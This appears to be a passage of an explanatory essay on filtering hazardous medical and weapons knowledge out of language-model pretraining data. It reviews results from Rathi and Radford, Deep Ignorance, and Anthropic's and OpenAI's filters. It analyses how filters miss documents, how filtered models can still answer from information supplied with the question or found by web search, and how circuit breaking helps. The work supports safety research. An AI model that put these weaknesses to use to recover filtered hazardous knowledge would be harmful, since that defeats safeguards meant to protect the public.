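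The models' written answers got worse too. Another language model, acting as judge, rated them correct about ten times less often than the unfiltered model's answers according to the paper's text, or up to twenty times less often according to one of its captions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it compared their temperatures and put both below freezing. The model had learned a regularity, how answers to health questions usually sound, but not the facts those answers should contain.

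Token removal did not make it harder to train a model to refuse medical questions, although a model without medical knowledge might have failed to recognize them. After training to refuse medical questions and answer others, the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Their filtered models were much worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

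### The effect of filtering at different model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering set back the larger ones more. A filtered model has a 100-fold slowdown if it predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computation. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

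The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less exact than it looks. If training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as is usual for models trained this way, the largest model used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The slowdown would then correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any tested, so the researchers must have extrapolated from their data.

The loss on medical text still fell as the filtered models grew, so a larger slowdown doesn't mean that a large filtered model knows less medicine than a small one. But the loss fell more slowly than it did without filtering, which widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered models as size increased.

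Larger models also needed less medical text, relative to the amount in their pretraining, to learn the subject afterwards. Filtering was still harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. To reach the unfiltered model's loss, the largest models needed 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after the unlearning method tested, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

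All these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter. This concern is reasonable, because Huang and colleagues found that larger OLMo models retain more of what they learn from rare examples.

### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by Anthropic on its own models. The researchers removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples.

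Filtering lowered the score on questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the reported 33% reduction. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop.

This effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering halved the margin over chance with the options shown and removed it almost completely with the options hidden. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward filtering too much, and their word list removed more than 8% of the web pages. Chen and colleagues don't report how much they removed, and they describe the model only as medium-sized. A narrower filter leaves more related science in the text, from which a model may infer some answers or rule out wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also took their questions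 from the WMDP collection and don't report checking whether the options give away the answers, so part of the remaining 5.8 points may not reflect knowledge of weapons.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers shows that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. They had no labelled examples of real harmful documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents that language models had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

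OpenAI has said that it too filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight model to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but it has given less detail (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of work but reveal very little about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues similarly complain that several developers mentioned filtering without explaining what they removed or how they tested the result. Without test results, outsiders can't tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or only declines to share it.

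### Documents that a filter misses

Suppose 1,000 documents state one fact, 10 state another, and a filter catches 95% of them. Assume for now that it misses each document independently. On average, 50 documents remain for the common fact and half a document for the rare one.

The number of documents remaining for the common fact will usually be between 36 and 64, and it will almost certainly not be zero. For the rare fact, the chance that no document remains is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that one remains is about 32%, and the chance that two or more remain is about 9%.

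Suppose also that each remaining document states the fact clearly, that the model trains on it once, and that nothing else in the text implies the fact. The common fact then gets about 50 exposures. As the experiments with invented biographies showed, whether that is enough depends on the model and the rest of its training text. Kandpal and colleagues measured a change in accuracy of ten percentage points per tenfold change in documents. At that rate, going from 1,000 documents to 50 would lower a large model's accuracy by only about 13 points.

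In 91% of cases, the model sees the rare fact at most once, and a model like OLMo-7B would probably lose what it gained from that exposure long before the end of training. But such a model might not have learned the fact from all ten documents either. The filter matters most for facts that the model would have learned from the unfiltered data but that now appear too few times. For a small model, that might be a fact in 500 documents, of which 25 remain. For the largest models, which know many obscure facts, it might be a fact in ten documents.

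The filter would have to catch 99.95% of the documents containing the common fact to leave half a document on average. A developer can get closer to this by lowering the threshold for removal, but the filter would then remove more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can suppress a subject well if it removes enough text, but their models also got worse at everything else.

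The least realistic assumption is that the filter misses each document independently. If the ten documents are copies of one article, the filter will probably treat them alike. Then there is a 95% chance that none remains and a 5% chance that all ten do. The average is still half a document, but the risk of several exposures is concentrated in a few facts.

Filters can also work poorly on a whole type of text. Suppose 92% of the relevant documents are scientific papers and 8% are forum posts, and a filter catches 99% of the papers but only half of the posts. It still catches about 95% of the documents overall. But if all 1,000 statements of a fact are in forum posts, about 500 of them remain. A filter can therefore catch most documents on a subject and still leave many statements of a particular fact.

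O'Brien and colleagues knew of this problem, because their expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. They had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, news articles and exams. They also added labelled web pages, but took them from documents that the word list had already flagged. The list's 98% success rate therefore doesn't measure how many relevant web pages it missed, and the true rate for ordinary web text may be lower.

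Rathi and Radford reversed some of their classifier's decisions at random, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. When they started filtering only after the first 40% of training, the slowdown was roughly a tenth as large as with filtering from the start.

### Information supplied with the question

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data keeps a model from storing facts about it, but the model can still understand a text about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, which they asked with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary because they only had to find the answer in it. Finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that a model learns from text on every subject, so filtering out one part of biology leaves that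 skill largely intact.

A safeguard called circuit breaking reduced this ability. It trains a finished model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts the model's internal processing. Filtering and circuit breaking together protected better than either alone, but no combination worked in every test.

This matters most for models that can search the web, since they can look up what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model adds little danger, because a person could use the same search engine. Their argument seems right for a model as weak as theirs, but it is less convincing for one that can find, compare and explain technical sources better than the person asking.

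The same ability has a legitimate use. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers could filter the sensitive material out of pretraining and give approved biologists a version connected to a database of that material. Rathi and Radford similarly propose giving the public the filtered model and trusted users a version with the full knowledge.
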